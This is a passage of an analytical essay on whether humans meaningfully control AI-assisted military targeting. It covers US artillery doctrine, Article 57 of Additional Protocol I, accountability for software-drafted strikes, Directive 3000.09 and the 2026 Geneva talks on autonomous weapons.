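At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses discussed whether targeting now moves too fast for people to verify. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the software's recommendation.

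The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing, not an investigation. Its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses made arguments about the general danger of military AI but could not establish what happened at Minab.

Mysyshyn's point about information fits the cases better than her point about time. Extra time helps when a reviewer can use it to find new information, but the officer with the final say at Minab would probably still have approved the attack after another ten minutes with the same record. He needed to see the 2019 note or a recent image. In Uruzgan, the ground commander needed to hear plainly that there were children in the convoy.

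### From air strikes to guns

These cases show that a human decision is not a safeguard in itself. They don't show that human checks are useless, because a check that works rarely leads to an investigation. If an observer notices children beside a truck and calls off the mission, there are no deaths to explain and probably no report.

These cases are also all air or missile strikes. Uruzgan is the closest to artillery, because a remote crew described a target to a commander who then decided on the attack. Minab more closely resembles the part of clearance that depends on stored records. A fire support officer who checks a mission against a no-strike list will see no reason to object if nobody has added the school to the list. None of the cases shows how accurately observers locate targets, since the weapons apparently hit the places or vehicles people had chosen.

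Armies rarely publish records of artillery missions, and mistakes in those missions may be harder to discover because the observer who identified the target is usually also the first to assess the result. An observer who mistook a farmer's truck for an ammunition truck will see it burn and may honestly report that an enemy truck was destroyed. In Uruzgan, soldiers reached the vehicles and corrected the account, but a battery firing far into enemy territory usually has nobody to send to check.

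Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check a decision afterwards, rather than from whether a human or a machine makes it. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. Artillery units can use drone video to check their decisions. Someone other than the observer could watch the recordings from a random sample of missions, including those that seemed to go well, and count how many targets were what the observer had reported.

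## What doctrine, law and international talks require of the human

A commander could order an artillery unit to start reviewing its recordings at any time, but army manuals, the law of war and national policy determine whether anyone must review them or look closely at a target. Governments have also argued in Geneva for years about whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. The new rules they have discussed would barely affect the software that artillery units are starting to use.

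### Four sentences about drones

The US Army's manual on observed fires, ATP 3-09.30, explains how forward observers request and correct artillery fire. The latest edition, from 2017, allows them to do this through a drone. Alexei Hoffman, the former observer, examined this and related manuals for his 2026 Modern War Institute article and found four sentences on the subject. They describe the process as "similar to" working with a crewed aircraft. They don't create a qualification for the job or explain how anyone approves a mission that starts with a drone.

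The manual's four sentences might be enough if a drone only replaced the observer's binoculars, because a trained observer would still be watching and could follow the rest of the manual to describe the target and ask for fire. The lack of guidance matters more when one soldier also checks for friendly troops, as the navigator in Zaporizhzhia did, or when software writes the request. Hoffman found no publication for Project Shrike that sets out what the soldier at the screen must know or be qualified to judge.

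The joint manual's rules on positive identification and target validation, described at the start, apply to a target seen on a screen as much as to one seen directly. According to Hoffman, the manual also calls for "well-trained and qualified personnel" to make engagement decisions, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops. Otherwise, it treats drones as aircraft that staff must route and keep apart from other traffic, and it doesn't specify what would qualify someone to decide to fire based on drone video. FM 3-09, the Army's main fire support manual, omits attack drones from its 2024 list of weapons that deliver lethal fire, though it mentions armed drones three times elsewhere.

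In March 2026 the Army announced that it would rewrite its drone doctrine at every level. Richard Creed, who directs the office in charge, said that units had spent most of the past year getting drones and learning to use them, and that the manuals would follow as units gained experience. Hoffman objects that the planned manuals cover who owns, flies and shoots down drones, while the fire support manuals stay unchanged. Waiting for experience makes sense for tactics, which change every few months in Ukraine. There is less reason to wait before deciding who may approve a mission, because American soldiers have already used Shrike in training and the Pentagon has been giving small units more freedom to buy and fly drones since July 2025.

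### The "unmanned fires observer"

Hoffman wants to make the navigator's job a certified position called "unmanned fires observer", held by a soldier trained to start a fire mission from drone video and carry it through approval. He thinks one paragraph in the observed fires manual would be enough to create the position, because a named position leads to a training requirement, then to places at a school, and finally to soldiers a commander can rely on. The joint manual would recognise the same qualification.

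There is a precedent from about twenty years ago, when the US Air Force could not supply enough of the specialists who direct air strikes for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The services agreed on a new qualification, the joint fires observer, which Hoffman held. It did not authorize soldiers to approve a strike, but it made commanders more willing to act on their reports.

Hoffman anticipates the objection that naming the job would push strike decisions too far down the chain of command. He replies that commanders can already delegate approval, and that observers have been allowed to start missions from drone video since 2017. The commander's legal duties would not change. "Qualifying this soldier moves no authority anywhere," he writes. For now, a commander who delegates approval is trusting someone whose training nobody has defined.

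That is right on paper, but Hoffman also wants commanders to be able to delegate approval to these soldiers when the fighting moves too fast for the chain above them. If a certificate made commanders more comfortable doing this, more decisions would probably move down, even with no change in the rules about authority. A trained soldier with the power to approve is better than an untrained one. It is much less clear that she is better than an observer and a separate fire support officer, because the officer may know about a patrol that she could not have learned about in training.

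An army could adopt the training, fail candidates who accept too many drafts that were made wrong on purpose, and still keep the second approval when there is time.

### What the law requires before and during an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take. People who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection of the kind hospitals have. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

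The United States has never ratified the protocol, though its own policy also requires feasible precautions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties.

The duty to verify a target depends on what is "feasible", which Britain and several other states understand as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones. If a drone can safely circle the barn for another minute to see what is in the truck, waiting that minute is probably feasible. If the truck's crew is about to fire on friendly soldiers, it may not be. The article sets no minimum number of seconds and doesn't require a second person to look. Software that speeds up the rest of the mission doesn't reduce the duty to verify. A second camera angle that opens in ten seconds may even increase what an officer has to do, because it makes another check feasible.

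The approving officer clearly decides upon the attack. He can't inspect every target himself, and the law lets him rely on other people's reports within reason. Relying on a software label is harder to defend if he doesn't know how often the software raises false alarms. If video is available on his screen and he presses "accept" without opening it, he has skipped a check he could have made.

The observer's legal duties are less clear when someone else approves her request. Switzerland once had a reservation saying that these duties bound only commanders at battalion level and above, but withdrew it in 2005. The officer who approves the request can't verify much without the observer, and after the first round lands, she may be the only person who can see that the target is wrong. Britain reads the duty to cancel as applying to people who have both the authority and the practical possibility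 of stopping the attack. Nobody can stop a shell in the air, but between rounds an observer who can order the guns to stop meets both conditions.

A software designer usually doesn't plan or decide upon any particular attack, so Article 57 hardly applies to him. Yet his choices determine what the officer can verify. An officer who sees a label and a map position but no video can check very little. Article 36 of the same protocol partly addresses this by requiring states to review whether a new weapon could be used lawfully, though a government might not regard software that only recommends targets as a weapon. Article 57 has more bearing on an engineer who loads a list of permitted targets for a particular mission, because she is helping to plan the attack.

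### Who is to blame when the proposal was wrong?

Suppose software labels the farmer's truck as an ammunition truck, an officer accepts the draft, and the farmer dies. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a program proposed the target. But if the officer made every feasible check and was honestly mistaken, the attack may have been lawful, and the farmer's family may have no legal right to compensation.

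Criminal guilt is even harder to establish. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and some courts have also convicted people who recklessly disregarded the risk to civilians. An officer who honestly believed the label would normally be guilty of neither, but his army could still punish him for carelessness, as General McChrystal punished officers after Uruzgan.

An observer with binoculars can also make an honest mistake, but investigators can ask her what she saw and why she took the truck for a military one. With a software draft, they may find that the program performed as well as its makers had promised, the commander set a tight time limit, and the officer accepted a plausible picture. The makers, the commander and the officer all contributed to the death, and each can blame the others.

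In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed draft language in Geneva under which people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but told delegates that responsibility means little without meaningful human control. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, told Reuters that some states see an accountability gap because the law of war binds states and individuals, not machines. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute analysis by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, describes the American position as being that commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a system all remain accountable. That position doesn't establish which of them could have prevented a particular mistake.

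It would be fairer to start by asking what the officer could have known. If the picture clearly showed a hay trailer, he should have noticed it. If no picture could show whose truck it was, and his commander told him to accept such drafts anyway, most of the blame belongs to the commander. If the developer knew that the software failed in snow and kept quiet, most of the blame belongs to the developer. To tell these cases apart, investigators need a log of what was on the officer's screen and how long he looked at it, because a log that records only his approval makes him the easiest person to blame.

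### "Appropriate levels" of judgement

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. In May 2026, Mako and Al-Thani still described the January 2023 version as the basis of US policy. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The level depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, so a system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

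The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass legal review and realistic testing, and it does not require a person to approve each target. Most of these weapons need senior officials' approval both before development and before use. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Mako and Al-Thani write that operators must in practice be able to intervene and override the system. That is stricter than the directive, which counts weapons with a human override as only one kind of autonomous weapon.

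"Semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior approval. They include weapons that point out possible targets to an operator and weapons that steer themselves to a target the operator has picked. The policy therefore depends on the operator making a real choice.

Mako and Al-Thani, who are otherwise fairly sympathetic to the American position, worry about this. They point to Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly proposed tens of thousands of people as targets in Gaza, about 10 percent of them wrongly. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each proposal. At that pace, one person would clear about 180 an hour, about 18 of them wrong. The figures come from anonymous Israeli officers, whose account the Israeli military disputes. In that account, a person approved each target, which would have satisfied a policy that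 required only human approval.

Austria, by contrast, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that humans "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons, and called for a treaty to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. Austria also wants to avoid countries interpreting the rules differently. Its position would give commanders less room, but it also leaves unclear whether a person who sets a search area and a list of targets, then waits, is "in control".

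### Thirty days of meetings in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026 an expert group of those states met for thirty days to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument should be binding. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. (The chairman stopped the clock that evening, and the meeting actually finished early on the 5th.)

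The report gives a working description of these weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires "control and human judgment" to make sure their use complies with that law. It also covers responsibility and sets out measures to reduce risk, including making sure that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects.

An earlier draft from December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". By the final week, the chairman had reordered the phrase. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records the debate. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a human must control the weapon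 throughout its operation, whereas people might exercise judgement in designing it, planning the mission or deciding to switch it on. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one on the understanding that humans exercise the control.

The new word order matters because "human" now describes only the judgement, so the control could come from a software boundary that the drone cannot cross. Britain defended this, arguing that armies control weapons through many measures and that people's judgement gives those measures their legal purpose.

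The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting the law of war, also told delegates that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate and limit them. It doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon. A boundary can help people control the effects, as long as the person who draws it knows what is inside.

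### How long must the person stay involved?

Ireland wanted people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Singapore was right about missiles, but in the Swedish drone trial there was probably time to ask a person. A single rule for both would either forbid useful defences or exempt drones from a human check even when there is time for one.

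Canada argued that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) had argued the year before that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because they can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only in the circumstances of that attack. This is a good argument against drawing up a list of targets in the morning and using it in a busy town at noon, but a weaker one against a short search of an empty range.

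The draft that delegates discussed that week included limits on the types of target, the area and the duration, but according to the Red Cross, it set no maximum for the area or duration. An earlier reference to the number of attacks had been removed, and several delegations wanted it restored.

Hours before the report's adoption, Türkiye put its reading of the text on record, according to a United Nations transcript. It said that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control, and that "must" only restates obligations each state already has. If that reading is right, the text helps explain the existing rules but bans nothing that was previously lawful.

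Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text of the talks dropped references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. For anyone who has to check a machine's proposals, the loss of reliability and traceability matters most, because reviewers need to know how often the software is wrong and investigators need to know why it made an error.

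A day earlier, the chairman had dropped another paragraph of the December draft, one saying that states were to refrain from making or acquiring weapons they could not use lawfully. He explained, according to another United Nations transcript, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He left the matter for possible later negotiations.

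### What the Red Cross wanted to add

In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the July draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but proposed two more rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and would restrict all others to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

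The first proposal is based on how hard it is for a machine to recognise that someone is wounded or trying to surrender. The Red Cross also fears that police or criminals would acquire such weapons.

The second deals with objects that are military targets only for a while. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus that is carrying soldiers, but the bus becomes protected again once it goes back to civilian use. A machine programmed to attack that bus may not detect the change. The same problem arises if soldiers borrow the farmer's truck to carry shells and return it an hour later.

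This rule would have barred any drone from choosing the propane tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because they are not military by nature. But it would not stop software from mistaking a tractor for a tank. The rule limits what people may tell a machine to look for, so it still depends on the machine recognising targets correctly and on people keeping it away from places where such a mistake is likely.

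### Two more years, and no agreement on a treaty

By September, 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belonged to the convention, about 55 percent of its members. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority can't start negotiations if any member objects.

Russia told the other members in September that existing law was enough and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, and it argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States also opposes new binding rules. It argues that existing law already requires human judgement and that a fixed standard would hold back armies facing enemies who ignore it. Austria called the agreed text "quite below our expectations" but wanted negotiations based on it, and warned that another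 round of discussion would settle nothing.

The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. Nearly 100 states had pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections had already led to several meetings being cancelled that week.

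Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that in October 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a call to negotiate an instrument. That number is larger partly because supporting a resolution commits a state to very little.

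Both assessments are fair. The mandate goes beyond discussion, since the group now has to develop an instrument. But the states that blocked a binding commitment in November can block it again in 2028, and they include some of the states most likely to build these weapons.

### Which arrangements the rules reach

Before the September text was adopted, the chairman recorded how the group understood its definition. Whether the definition covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not what its makers designed it for. A weapon is autonomous if people name only a class of target and the machine determines which objects to identify and attack. The machine does not count as selecting targets when people have already picked out a specific group of them, such as a particular formation.

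This distinction places most of the arrangements fairly clearly:

| Arrangement | Article 57 | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone as camera | Binds the people who plan or decide on the attack | Adds little | Outside |
| Software that marks objects | The same people must still verify the target | At most semi-autonomous, with no senior approval | Outside |
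| Software that drafts the request | The same | At most semi-autonomous, with no senior approval | Outside |
| Drone that completes an attack a person chose | Binds that person, who must cancel if the target proves wrong and stopping is still possible | Semi-autonomous, with no senior approval | Probably outside, unless the drone can also choose targets |
| Drone that chooses | Binds whoever sets the limits and launches it | Covered, usually with senior approval | Covered, but not binding |

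The Swedish drone falls in the bottom row because people chose only a class of vehicle. A drone with the same ability may stay in that row even if its crew normally picks each target by hand, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do. This closes the loophole of buying an autonomous drone and promising never to use its autonomous mode.

Project Shrike falls outside the Geneva definition no matter how little its user looks at the screen, because people still pass on the mission and fire the guns. Software like Maven also falls outside the definition when it recommends a site for a missile strike. The two additions the Red Cross wants would not change this, because they also concern weapons that select their own targets.

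The strongest international rule for these middle arrangements is still the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. It applies to every attack, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a soldier obeyed it. The number of approvals doesn't show this, and no rule discussed in Geneva would require an army to record how long its soldiers looked at proposals or how many wrong ones they accepted.
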